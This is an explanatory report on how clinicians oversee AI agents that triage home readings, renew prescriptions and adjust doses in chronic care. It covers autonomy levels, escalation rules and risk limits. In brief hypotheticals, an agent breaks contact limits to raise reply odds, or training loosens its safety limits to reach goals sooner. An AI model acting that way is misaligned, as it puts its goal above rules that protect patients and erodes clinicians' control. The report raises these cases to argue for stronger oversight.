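# Clinician Oversight of Autonomous AI Agents in Chronic Disease Care

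## AI agents in chronic care and the clinicians who supervise them

An AI agent in chronic disease care is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as health records, messages and drug orders. Companies and health systems use these agents to read measurements that patients take at home, phone and message patients, renew prescriptions and, within limits, change doses. Clinicians supervise the agents but would gain little from them if they had to check every step, so somebody has to decide which actions an agent takes alone and which it hands over to a clinician.

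An escalation is when an agent hands a case or a proposed action to a clinician, and a trigger is a measurable condition that causes an escalation. In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, a design paper from the company Altitude, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose three triggers: the agent's uncertainty, the risk of the action, and the time a patient has gone without improving. The third makes sense only in light of the normally slow pace of chronic treatment.

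### How chronic treatment works

Hypertension, type 2 diabetes and heart failure last for years, and managing them mostly means repeating the same steps. The clinician takes a measurement, compares it with a target, starts a drug or raises a dose, waits for the drug to work, and measures again.

Hypertension and type 2 diabetes have numerical treatment targets. Using thresholds from treatment guidelines, Singh and colleagues count hypertension as controlled when a treated patient's systolic pressure (the higher figure, as the heart beats) is below 130 mmHg and the diastolic pressure (the lower figure, between beats) is below 80. For type 2 diabetes, they use an HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly the previous three months, below 7.0%. Clinicians adjust the HbA1c target for people who are frail or prone to dangerously low blood sugar. Heart failure with a weakened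 pumping chamber has no equivalent number, so the aim is to get the patient onto the full set of recommended drugs at their target doses, usually through a series of small increases.

The diseases also differ in how often anyone can check whether treatment is working. A home cuff can measure blood pressure every day, while laboratories typically measure HbA1c once a quarter. An agent managing blood pressure therefore gets much faster feedback on a dose change than one relying on HbA1c alone.

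Gaps between visits also slow insulin adjustment. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, Sharif Vakili, a primary care physician who runs the company UpDoc, described the usual routine. The patient starts on a dose, records glucose at home and brings the numbers to the next appointment, perhaps three months later, when the physician changes the dose. A patient who needs four increases, each at a quarterly visit, spends a year reaching the required dose.

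A visit doesn't guarantee a change in treatment either. Therapeutic inertia is the failure to start or intensify treatment when the patient's results call for it, and Singh and colleagues regard it as well documented in ordinary practice. For example, a physician may see a systolic pressure of 148, suspect that the patient was nervous, and decide to check again at the next visit. This may be good judgement on any one occasion, but the patient goes untreated if it happens at several visits.

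Remote patient monitoring addresses part of the problem. It is the collection and clinical review of measurements that patients take outside the clinic, with devices such as blood pressure cuffs, scales and glucose sensors. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 13.5 million remote monitoring services were delivered between 2019 and 2023 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. But monitoring speeds up only the measuring. A daily reading can't improve care until someone reviews it and acts, and clinics that receive thousands of readings may not have anyone available to do this.

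### From advice to action

Hospitals have used clinical decision support software for decades. Early versions followed fixed rules, such as warning when two prescribed drugs interact, and later ones used machine learning to produce risk scores. Both produce advice, and a person does everything that follows.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists the criteria for this exclusion. Two of the criteria are that the software must address its recommendations to a health professional and must let that professional review the basis for them rather than rely primarily on the output.

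An agent adds four capacities, according to *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026): planning (breaking a goal into steps), action (carrying out steps through tools), reflection (checking the results) and memory (keeping context over time). A conventional alert compares a single home reading with a threshold. Sentinel, the agent that Kim and colleagues built at the monitoring company AnsibleHealth, first retrieves the patient's diagnoses, medications, recent encounters and past readings, then decides what else to look up. It made about ten retrievals per reading on average, and around fourteen for the readings it then classified as emergencies.

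Sentinel's output is still a classification, which a clinician can ignore. Moving from recommending actions to executing them is a larger step, because a clinician can stop bad advice before it reaches the patient but may have no chance to stop a bad action. Dinc and Ardic report that, for this reason, current applications mostly do preparatory and information-gathering work and require explicit human approval for high-impact actions.

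### The four jobs agents now do

As of late 2026, agents do four jobs in chronic care.

- Triage of home readings: agents such as Sentinel sort incoming blood pressures, oxygen levels and weights by how soon a clinician needs to respond.
- Dose adjustment: UpDoc's system gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions that it computes from the doses, adjustment algorithm and glucose targets a clinician has entered, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product.
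- Prescription renewal: in Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI system that checks a patient's existing prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and proposes a renewal, which a doctor must for now approve before it reaches the pharmacy, as Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports.
- Patient outreach: agents contact patients and book their appointments, work that UpDoc (2026) already classes in a press release as a traditional, administrative use of AI.

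The stakes differ between these jobs. A reminder sent to the wrong patient wastes a phone call, while a wrong insulin dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. But developers want to combine the jobs. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, has awarded contracts for heart failure agents that would support patients between visits and call in the care team when needed. The agency wants the technology to help schedule appointments, write and modify prescriptions, and recommend when a human should step in. The agents are still in development, and the teams have 24 months from the award to submit a package for FDA authorisation.

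### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

"A clinician oversees the system" can describe very different arrangements. In the strictest, nothing reaches the patient until a clinician approves it. In a looser arrangement, the agent proceeds by default while a clinician watches and can stop it. In an even looser one, the agent acts and a clinician later reviews some or all of what it did.

A Utah pilot outside chronic care shows how a company can move from prior approval to retroactive review. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels. For its first 100 patients, a physician checks every prescription before release, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The app then prescribes for another 400 patients without waiting for approval, and a physician reviews those prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician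 checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. August AI's Utah pilot, which covers renewals of maintenance drugs for stable adults, will also start with prior approval and move to retroactive review only in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Utah could permit these pilots because it waived legal requirements that would otherwise keep AI from handling prescriptions, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

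Both pilots go straight from approval to retrospective review, without a stage of live monitoring. Live monitoring by clinicians fits poorly with chronic care, where an agent may contact a patient at any hour and no clinician sits at a screen waiting. Singh and colleagues propose a version better suited to a clinic, in which the system shows the clinician a proposed medication change and proceeds if the clinician doesn't reply within a set time. ARPA-H is instead paying a Stanford team to build a second AI system that monitors the clinical agents in real time.

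A later review protects patients less when harm arrives quickly. A physician who reviews last week's acne prescriptions will find some patients with dry, red skin and can change their treatment, but last week's insulin doses may already have put a patient in hospital.

Clinicians can also approve an agent's decisions in bulk. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that he permits dose changes in advance and sets limits for each patient within which the agent can act. Some software needs less clinician approval than this, and removing the clinician from each decision doesn't require a language model. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* reports on MODI, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its maker, DreaMed Diabetes, says in *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI, Bringing Automated Insulin Dose Recommendations* (2026)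 that the app recommends insulin doses directly to patients, and that no clinician has to configure the initial settings or approve individual changes. The company does not describe MODI as an agent.

### A worked example: 467 home readings

Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel on past readings from AnsibleHealth's patients and compared its ratings with the majority vote of a clinician panel. After they excluded ties, 467 readings remained. The counts below are calculated from the figures they report. "Flagged" means Sentinel rated the reading urgent or an emergency.

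| | Clinicians: needs action within a day | Clinicians: can wait or needs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel flagged it | 92 | 52 |
| Sentinel did not flag it | 12 | 311 |

The agent caught 92 of the 104 readings that the panel judged to need action, a sensitivity of 88.5%. It correctly left alone 311 of the other 363, a specificity of 85.7%. The remaining 52 were false alarms, which the agent flagged and the panel would not have. The panel could be wrong about a patient, however. When two physicians took a second look at 17 of the most severe apparent over-reactions, they sided with the agent on every one.

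The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many readings need action, as well as on the system's sensitivity and specificity. In this sample of elderly, very ill people, 22% of readings needed action, so nearly two thirds of the alerts were correct. If the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, monitors 1,000 healthier people who each send one reading a day, and 10 of those readings need action, it will catch about 9 of them and raise about 142 false alarms. Roughly 94% of its alerts will be false.

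A nurse reviewing those 151 alerts opens one, sees that the patient missed a tablet but has since taken it, and downgrades the alert. Rejecting or modifying a system's recommendation in this way is called an override. By the hundredth alert, she has found almost nothing and is skimming. This alert fatigue, a decline in attention caused by too many unimportant alerts, puts the 9 real cases at risk even though the system caught them. Later she reaches a reading that the system has wrongly marked as harmless, and she accepts the label without opening the record. Accepting a machine's output without an adequate check is called automation bias. The same reviewer can make both errors in one afternoon, dismissing correct alerts out of fatigue and accepting wrong labels out of trust.

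Automation bias can also make prior approval a weaker safeguard than it appears. A physician who approves two hundred renewals in an hour has formally reviewed each one, but has spent an average of only 18 seconds on it.

### Too few escalations or too many

Every system in this field faces a trade-off in how often the agent escalates cases to clinicians. If it escalates too few, some patients suffer harm that a clinician would have prevented, while escalating too many exhausts reviewers and slows treatment.

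If the nurse spends five minutes on each of her 151 alerts, she has over twelve hours of work from one day's readings. The clinic can raise the alert threshold, but it will then miss some of the 9 real cases unless the system also gets better at distinguishing them from false alarms. Kim and colleagues call missed cases undertriage and false alarms overtriage, and argue that overtriage may be as dangerous as undertriage at scale. They attribute the failure of several large trials of heart failure monitoring to large volumes of unfiltered data.

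Slow clinician approval can also harm patients, though this harm is harder to see. If an agent proposes a dose increase and the request sits in a physician's queue for three weeks, the patient stays above target during that time and loses much of the advantage over quarterly visits. A renewal that waits too long leaves the patient without tablets. Harm from an agent's wrong action can usually be traced to a specific date and a responsible party, whereas slow treatment leads to a stroke or failing kidneys years later, and nobody connects these to the queue. Institutions that count only the harm from wrong actions are therefore likely to set their thresholds too cautiously.

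### How much of this is proposal or simulation

Most published design work on dividing decisions between agents and clinicians consists of proposals or simulations. Singh and colleagues used synthetic patients to test how an agent should learn from clinicians of varying skill. They did not test the rules that send decisions to clinicians, because that would have required a model of how clinicians respond. Dinc and Ardic present their clinical examples as illustrative scenarios. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, offer a conceptual framework that they say still needs empirical validation. They write that agents working with little real-time review are beyond most current deployments, and that oversight standards and escalation rules for them are still unclear.

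The Sentinel study is closer to practice, since it used readings from real patients. But Sentinel ran offline on historical data, no treatment depended on its answers, and most of the study's authors work for AnsibleHealth.

Clearance and deployment don't supply the missing evidence. The FDA summary for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency cleared the product as substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin system, with usability studies and software documentation in support. Vakili cites a randomised trial with good results, but it followed patients for only two months and tested a research system that predates the company.

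People who work in the field describe AI agents in more modest terms than the marketing does. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, concludes that agentic AI in healthcare mostly means tightly bounded assistance, and one participant said, "we don't like autonomy here." The study appeared in February, before UpDoc announced its clearance in June and Utah announced the August AI and Nolla pilots in October.

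## Separating operational actions from clinical ones

Before a clinic can decide which of an agent's actions need a clinician, it needs a list of what the agent can do. The easiest place to start is with the agent's tools. An agent that can open the health record, send texts, book appointments, fill in orders and transmit prescriptions has five tools but dozens of possible actions, because each tool has several uses. It can text a patient a note about parking, a reminder to measure blood pressure, or an instruction to inject two more units of insulin. The list therefore needs an entry for each use of a tool, with the patients it applies to.

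The American Medical Association released a non-binding framework in October 2026 that starts in much the same way. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, clinicians should identify the AI's task, patients and setting, and define what it may do and under what oversight. Everyone who supervises the agent should also know what it may do, because they can't oversee it otherwise. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* uses the term "automation surprise" for when a clinician discovers that an agent sent a message or submitted a form without their direction, and counts it as a safety event even if the action was correct.

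Sorting the list is harder. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a computer security guide, sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and advises leaders to set an agent's autonomy separately for each class. These classes work for risks common to all software, such as irreversible deletions. But a note about parking and an instruction about insulin both count as "sending", so medicine needs a division based on how an action affects the patient's care.

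### Two layers of action

Singh and colleagues divide an agent's actions into a clinical layer and an operational layer. Clinical actions target the patient's disease directly and include starting a drug, changing a dose, ordering laboratory tests, referring to a specialist and working up a diagnosis. Operational actions affect whether and when clinical actions happen, and include scheduling, confirming appointments, contacting patients and checking that a planned step took place.

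Clinical and operational actions affect health by different routes. A new drug lowers blood pressure directly, provided the patient takes it. A phone call can lower it only indirectly, by making the patient more likely to attend the visit where a clinician prescribes the drug.

Singh and colleagues keep the operational and clinical layers apart mainly because mixing them hides why patients do badly. Suppose two clinics each bring 30% of their uncontrolled patients to target. At the first, the recommended drug changes work in 60% of the patients who receive them, but half of the changes never happen because patients miss visits or don't collect prescriptions (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). At the second, 75% of the changes go through, but only 40% of those work (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3). The first clinic needs better follow-through and the second needs better prescribing. If the data include only recommendations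 and outcomes, the clinics look identical, and an agent trained on the first clinic's data may rate effective drugs as ineffective.

Singh and colleagues call the probability that a recommended action is carried out its execution intensity, ε, and split it into two factors:

ε = ε_cap × ε_will

The factor ε_cap is the clinic's capacity, the probability that it delivers an action once a clinician has decided on it. The other factor, ε_will, is the clinician's willingness to start the action when the clinic could deliver it. The paper gives realistic values of ε as 25% for platforms that work through an insurer and 50% for those embedded in a care provider. If those figures are right, at least half of all recommendations are never carried out, whichever drug is chosen.

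The split also affects what the agent should do next. An agent can raise capacity by booking a visit or arranging a lift for a patient with no car, but booking more visits will not persuade a reluctant physician to intensify treatment. The formula assumes that the two factors are independent. I expect this assumption to fail in some clinics, since physicians who have seen referrals produce no result may stop making them.

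 Singh and colleagues themselves concede that data can't always separate capacity from willingness.

The layers also help determine what an agent may do alone. Singh and colleagues' routing rule sends each proposed action to autonomous execution, review with a default, or a clinician's decision. Initially, only operational actions qualify for autonomous execution. They estimate that at least 70% of routine scheduling and outreach could run autonomously in a well-equipped clinic, though no deployment has tested this estimate.

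Their simulation doesn't test the division either. The simulated agent chose among three levels of medication, each with or without outreach, and the researchers set outreach to raise patients' adherence by 0.30, so they assumed the benefit of operational work. They also didn't compare the agent with one that lacked the two layers, so the case for the division depends on the causal argument.

### Cases on the border

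Laboratory tests seem to fall into both categories. Singh and colleagues list laboratory orders as clinical but also describe operational actions that schedule laboratory orders. These statements are compatible if ordering a test and booking it are separate actions. Deciding that a patient needs a potassium test is a clinical judgement because the result may change the treatment and somebody has to act on it. Finding a time for a test that a clinician has already ordered is operational. If a physician has approved an HbA1c test every three months, the agent can book each one without a new clinical decision.

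A clinic has good reason to write such standing orders. Singh and colleagues want the agent, in some cases, to seek a new measurement before it proposes another change of treatment whose effect nobody could yet see. An agent that must ask permission for every test can't do this quickly. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026), a conceptual review, makes a similar distinction. The agent may spot a missing test by itself, but a clinician must confirm its suggestion of an additional one.

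Booking a test can also involve a diagnostic choice, even when it looks like scheduling. Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025), in *From chat to act*, imagine an agent that receives a new patient with suspected giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Without human involvement, the agent retrieves a blood result, checks the record for reasons to avoid steroids and reserves an ultrasound slot. Choosing ultrasound as the next test is part of the diagnostic workup, so the agent did some of that workup if it made the choice. If the department's protocol sends every such patient to ultrasound, clinicians made the choice when they wrote the protocol, and the agent only books the slot.

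Refill reminders are harder to deal with because they are plainly operational but can still do harm. Singh and colleagues give them as an example of an action that can run without a clinician. But if a patient's kidneys have deteriorated so much that metformin, a common diabetes drug, is no longer safe, a reminder helps keep her on a drug she should stop. The same can happen if a physician stops the drug at ten o'clock and the agent sends a reminder at eleven based on the record it read at nine. A reminder works by getting the patient to take the drug, so it can be no safer than the drug is for that patient. The agent should therefore reread the medication list and the relevant results immediately before sending one.

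Renewing a prescription goes further than reminding the patient to collect it. Renewal is a clinical action even though the treatment stays the same, because whoever renews a drug has decided not to stop it. The checks in August AI's Utah pilot are consistent with this view. According to Holland & Knight, the system compares each request with pharmacy data and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidality before it authorises 30, 60 or 90 days of an existing drug. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

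Scheduling can cause harm through delay. If an agent offers a patient with a systolic pressure of 185 and a new headache the next free appointment, three weeks away, it has taken an operational action but also made a dangerous triage decision. How often this happens is unknown, but the possibility shows that an operational action isn't necessarily safe. The label "operational" or "clinical" describes how an action affects health, and the clinic has to judge the possible harm separately.

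*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* similarly distinguishes an AI system's autonomy from the impact of its work at research sites. A system can have the same autonomy when writing an internal administrative summary as when writing an explanation of consent for trial participants, but a mistake in the consent explanation matters far more.

### Rules on consent, frequency and hours

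Some rules apply to an agent even when it only sends a reminder. Singh and colleagues list patient consent, limits on how often the agent may contact the patient, and limits on the hours of contact. For the frequency limits, they cite the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a US law that restricts automated calls and texts.

They insist that a separate supervisory layer of software enforce these rules, so that the agent can't weigh them against its goal. Otherwise, an agent trained to bring patients' conditions under control might call a fourth time in one day, or text at eleven at night, because doing so slightly improves the odds of a reply. Writing the rules into a language model's instructions isn't enough, because the model's behaviour varies from run to run and it may sometimes fail to follow them. The supervisory layer has to check every action before it reaches the patient.

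An agent might propose texting a patient at 9:10 p.m. about a missed blood test. The software first checks that the request is valid and that the number belongs to her. It then looks up whether she has agreed to texts, how many times the clinic has contacted her that week, and what time it is where she lives. If the clinic's rules bar contact after 8 p.m., the software holds the message until morning, however valuable the agent estimates it to be.

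Contacts are harder to count when an agent can use several channels. Singh and colleagues describe a proposed system for patients who have just left hospital, in which the agent chooses among an AI phone call, a text, a portal message, a nurse's call, a home visit by a community health worker and contact with a relative. If the system counts contacts separately for each channel, a patient can receive six in a day without any single limit being exceeded. Consent to one channel also doesn't cover the others, especially a call to a relative, which may reveal that the patient is ill.

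Strict limits can leave the agent unable to reach someone who needs help. The discharge system has 48 hours to make contact but may use up its permitted attempts on the first day. Or a home reading may look dangerous at two in the morning, when the rules forbid routine messages. The clinic should decide in advance who takes over, such as a nurse in the first case and the on-call physician in the second.

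### Who authorises the action

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a gradient of five levels for deciding who must approve an action, which the action's layer alone doesn't determine. The article is a viewpoint, and Liu and Liu state that its examples illustrate their reasoning but don't establish that delegated action is safe. The examples below apply the levels to lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

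| Level | Liu and Liu's name | Example with lisinopril |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The agent displays the patient's home readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends raising the dose from 10 to 20 mg |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It fills in the order, and a physician approves it before release |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It raises the dose itself, within limits a physician has set |
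| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages her blood pressure over months and adapts the plan as she responds |

A level applies to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. The level depends on whether the system has the authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises each case.

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the gradient. The first lies between A1 and A2, where the agent begins to prepare actions that are ready to execute. A physician who receives only advice has to write the order and will probably think about the dose while doing so, but a finished order takes only a click. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation for the specific case before the order is released.

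At the second boundary, between A2 and A3, the agent begins to act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. If a physician approves a range of insulin doses in advance and the agent later chooses a dose within that range, the choice falls at A3 because the physician authorised a policy, not the specific dose. Other classifications also emphasise this step. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing an order autonomously, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* identifies the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition.

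A clinic can cross the second boundary without noticing. If a proposed dose change goes ahead because the physician didn't reply in time, nobody has explicitly authorised it, so by Liu and Liu's definition it is at A3 even though the physician had a chance to object. Draft legislation that Utah's AI office posted in November 2026 likewise doesn't count it as "meaningful review" when an output proceeds unless a clinician stops it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft also excludes review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. A physician who spends 18 seconds on each renewal might well fail that test, in which case a nominally A2 system is really working at A3. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office has invited comments on it.

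Sources disagree about how far up the gradient agents should go. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) uses a four-level scale for prescribing and places most commercial products on the lower two levels, assistive and semi-autonomous. PHTI argues that AI will deliver its full value only if it progresses to supervised and then full autonomy. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. The answer depends partly on where care fails. If patients mostly miss visits and tests, a clinic can gain a great deal by delegating outreach to agents while physicians keep approving every prescription. If the delay is in the physicians' queue, better outreach will make the queue longer.

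### Risk strata for kidney care

Thongprayoon and colleagues combine the two questions in a scale with three risk levels. An agent may carry out low-risk operational tasks automatically, such as monitoring results, organising data and drafting documents. A clinician must confirm moderate-risk tasks, including proposed medication adjustments and recommendations to consult a kidney specialist. Clinicians make high-risk decisions, such as starting or stopping drugs that suppress the immune system, and the agent only provides support.

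A single scale is easier to remember, and it suits a field in which many treatment errors are serious. It is also stricter on ordinary drug changes, because Thongprayoon and colleagues require a clinician to review and approve a standard intensification, while Singh and colleagues would let it proceed if no clinician responds within a certain period. Neither group has tested its rule in a clinic.

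The scale gives less guidance on contact with patients. All its low-risk examples take place inside the clinic's own systems, whereas most of Singh and colleagues' operational actions reach the patient. Thongprayoon and colleagues allow agents to talk to patients under protocols that clinicians define, but an appointment reminder does not clearly fit any of the three strata. They also accept that the thresholds should vary with the setting, with stricter approval in intensive care than in chronic disease monitoring.

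### Ten actions for one patient

The example patient is a 61-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and hypertension. She takes metformin, 10 mg of lisinopril and a nightly dose of long-acting insulin. Her home systolic pressure averages 146, and her last HbA1c, four months ago, was 8.2%. Her physician has a standing order for an HbA1c every three months. The table shows how a fairly cautious clinic might classify what the agent could do for her. Liu and Liu devised their levels for clinical decision support, so applying them to bookings and reminders goes slightly beyond their original purpose.

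| Action | Layer | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise her home readings for the physician | Neither | A0 | It gives information and proposes nothing |
| Suggest an additional diabetes drug | Clinical | A1 | The physician decides and writes any order |
| Book the overdue HbA1c | Operational | A3 | The standing order already covers the test |
| Order an extra potassium test | Clinical | A2 | Somebody must judge the need and act on the result |
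| Remind her to collect her metformin | Operational | A3 | It runs alone only after a fresh check of her kidney results |
| Renew lisinopril at the same dose | Clinical | A2 | Renewal is a decision not to stop the drug |
| Move her follow-up visit from next week to next month | Operational | A2 | Her pressure is high, and delay could harm her |
| Prepare an order for 20 mg of lisinopril | Clinical | A2 | The physician must approve it before release |
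| Send that order if the physician hasn't replied in three days | Clinical | A3 | Silence is not case-specific approval |
| Raise her insulin by two units within her physician's limits | Clinical | A3 | The physician approved the limits, not this dose |

The layer and the level often don't match. Moving the visit is operational but needs approval, while the insulin change is clinical and the agent makes it alone. UpDoc's insulin system resembles the last row, though it may also withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. The two lisinopril orders have the same dose and differ only in what happens if the physician doesn't respond.

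The same action can also change classification when the type of physician review changes. The renewal is at A2 as long as a physician approves it first. If the clinic moves to retrospective review, as August AI plans to do in the later phases of its pilot, the renewal moves to A3.

Agents often combine several actions, which makes the table harder to apply. A request to "arrange her blood pressure follow-up" might include choosing a test, booking it and texting her to keep taking her tablets until then. The clinic has to split the request into these parts, or the agent may order a test when it had permission only to book one. Two clinicians may also split or classify the same request differently, and Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of how consistently different people apply their levels.

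## Setting limits by risk

Because an agent can be confident and wrong, Singh and colleagues reserve decisions where a mistake could do serious damage for a clinician, however confident the agent is. Their examples are starting a drug at a high dose, treating a patient with an active acute problem, and acting against a patient's recorded preferences. A clinic has to go beyond these examples and assess every action its own agent can take, so it needs to know what makes one action more dangerous than another.

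### What makes an action dangerous

The risk of a medication error depends on how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. Too much of a statin, a cholesterol drug, may cause sore muscles, while too much insulin can cause a seizure or death. Canceling an order doesn't necessarily undo the harm. If an agent raises the dose of a blood pressure drug too far and the patient faints and breaks a hip, the physician can lower the dose that afternoon, but the patient may never walk as well again.

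The faster a drug can cause harm, the less time there is to notice a mistake. Lisinopril can raise potassium to a dangerous level, but this usually takes days or weeks, so a blood test a week or two after a dose increase will catch most cases in time. A clinic that is willing to let an agent increase the dose can require that the test be booked first. Insulin can cause harm too quickly for a later test to help.

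Drug class roughly indicates how severe harm could be and how quickly it could occur. Insulin, blood thinners and opioids have a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a harmful one, and Utah's renewal pilot excludes some drugs. But limits based on drug class also have to account for the patient's latest results, as the example of metformin and failing kidneys shows.

The size of a dose change matters only relative to the current dose. Two extra units is a 5% increase for someone who injects 40 units a night and a 20% increase for someone who injects 10. Small changes also add up, so a limit on the size of each change does little without limits on how often changes can occur and on the total.

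Acute illness can make a previously safe dose unsafe. Infections tend to raise blood sugar, so an agent that works only from glucose readings may increase the insulin of a patient with a stomach bug who can't keep food down. The agent has to ask about symptoms before it changes a dose.

A medically safe treatment can still conflict with the patient's wishes. If a woman has told her physician that she won't take insulin, prescribing it is wrong even if the dose is correct. Her refusal can be hard to find because it may be in a free-text note from three years ago. If she first mentions it to the agent on the phone, that should also send her case to a clinician. Otherwise, the agent may keep treating her refusal as a missed dose.

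### When review is worth its cost

Most proposed actions are less clear-cut, and for these a clinic has to compare what review prevents with what it costs. Call the chance that a proposed action is wrong p, the chance that a reviewing clinician catches the error c, and the average harm from an error that reaches the patient H. If the agent acts alone, the expected harm is p × H. If it escalates, the clinician misses a share 1 − c of the errors, so the expected harm falls to p × (1 − c) × H, but the clinic pays for the review (R) and the patient bears the harm of waiting (D). Escalation is the better choice when

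p × c × H > R + D

Minutes of clinician time can serve as a common unit for comparing the two sides. A harm of 200 means the clinic would spend 200 minutes of clinician time to prevent it. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from a study.

| Proposed action | p | c | H | p × c × H | R | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a patient to take metformin | 1% | 50% | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Agent acts alone |
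| Add two units to an existing insulin dose | 3% | 50% | 200 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Agent acts alone |
| Write a first insulin prescription | 10% | 70% | 1,000 | 70 | 10 | 10 | Escalate |

The H of 200 for the insulin increase is an average over all wrong increases, most of which do no harm. It assumes that one wrong increase in a hundred causes severe low blood sugar, and that the clinic would spend 20,000 minutes, about eight weeks of one clinician's full-time work, to prevent one such episode. If the true figure is three in a hundred, H rises to 600 and the left side to 9, and the agent should escalate. If H is 200 but a physician answers within the hour, the delay term D falls almost to zero and the two sides are about equal.

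Under the rule, poor review can justify letting the agent act alone even when the expected harm is high. If a hurried physician catches only 10% of the errors in first insulin prescriptions, the left side drops from 70 to 10, below the 20 for review and delay. Skipping such a review is better than waiting for it, but the expected harm of letting the agent prescribe alone is still 100. The rule compares only these two options, but the clinic could also give the physician more time or not let the agent prescribe insulin at all.

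Overconfidence causes a similar problem. If the agent estimates its chance of error on a first insulin prescription at 0.1%, the left side is 0.7 and the agent acts alone. The clinic can prevent this by setting a minimum value of p for each kind of action, which turns the rule into a fixed risk limit. With a minimum of 5%, c at 70% and R + D at 20, every action with an average harm above about 571 (20 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7)) goes to a clinician, however confident the agent is.

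### Why people set the limits

Singh and colleagues take an agent's risk limits from clinical and regulatory constraints, although the agent could in principle learn them from the same data it uses to learn how to treat patients. In their simulation, the agent earns a reward when a patient first reaches each of three milestones, such as a 15 mmHg drop in systolic pressure, and receives a penalty for each action. The penalty depends on the action and not on what happens afterwards, so a patient's fall or a night of severe low blood sugar leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent also learned its limits from this reward, training would loosen them whenever looser limits brought the milestones sooner.

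Developers could add a penalty for injuries, but severe injuries are rare, so the training data may contain very few. The data also reflect clinicians' caution. If physicians never gave frail patients a high starting dose, the records contain no injuries from such doses, and software trained on them may treat the dose as safe. Singh and colleagues point to an earlier system that learned from intensive care records how to treat sepsis. Later analysis found that it appeared to outperform physicians partly because of how it was evaluated.

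Physicians can also read and question written limits, which is difficult with a threshold embedded in a trained model. For example, they can easily check "never more than 40 units" against a patient's history.

People can set bad limits. If a physician caps every patient at 20 units of insulin, the agent will stop at 20 even when a patient needs more, which automates therapeutic inertia. Clinics should therefore revise limits in light of results, and data can inform the revision as long as a person makes the change.

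### The protocols nurses and pharmacists already use

Pre-authorised limits existed before AI agents. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) note in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that nurses and pharmacists in some health systems adjust patients' insulin under a protocol. Such a protocol typically gives a starting dose, a target, the size of each dose change and the results that require a call to the physician, and the nurse doesn't ask permission for each change within it. Patients can also adjust their own doses. Nayak and colleagues cite several studies that found this safe and effective, though patients need continuing education and monitoring to follow the instructions properly.

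Delegating to software may be legally similar to delegating to a nurse, but a nurse can also use her own judgement and knowledge of the patient. If a patient sounds confused on the phone, she can stop and find out why, even if the protocol doesn't mention confusion. She may know that he lives alone and has started skipping dinner. Software has only the inputs and rules it has been given, so its protocol has to cover what a nurse would handle by judgement, or at least make the software stop when something falls outside the rules.

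A faulty software update could also give thousands of patients the wrong dose on the same night, whereas a nurse who misreads a protocol puts only her own patients at risk. But software can check in with every patient every day, which few nursing teams have the staff to do.

### Limits set by the physician: UpDoc

FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc's software in a letter dated December 2025, and UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026. The software is available only on prescription, and FDA specifies that patients with type 1 diabetes shouldn't use it. The clinician also sets limits in the protocol that the software uses to compute each dose, including a maximum dose and what should happen if blood sugar goes too low or too high.

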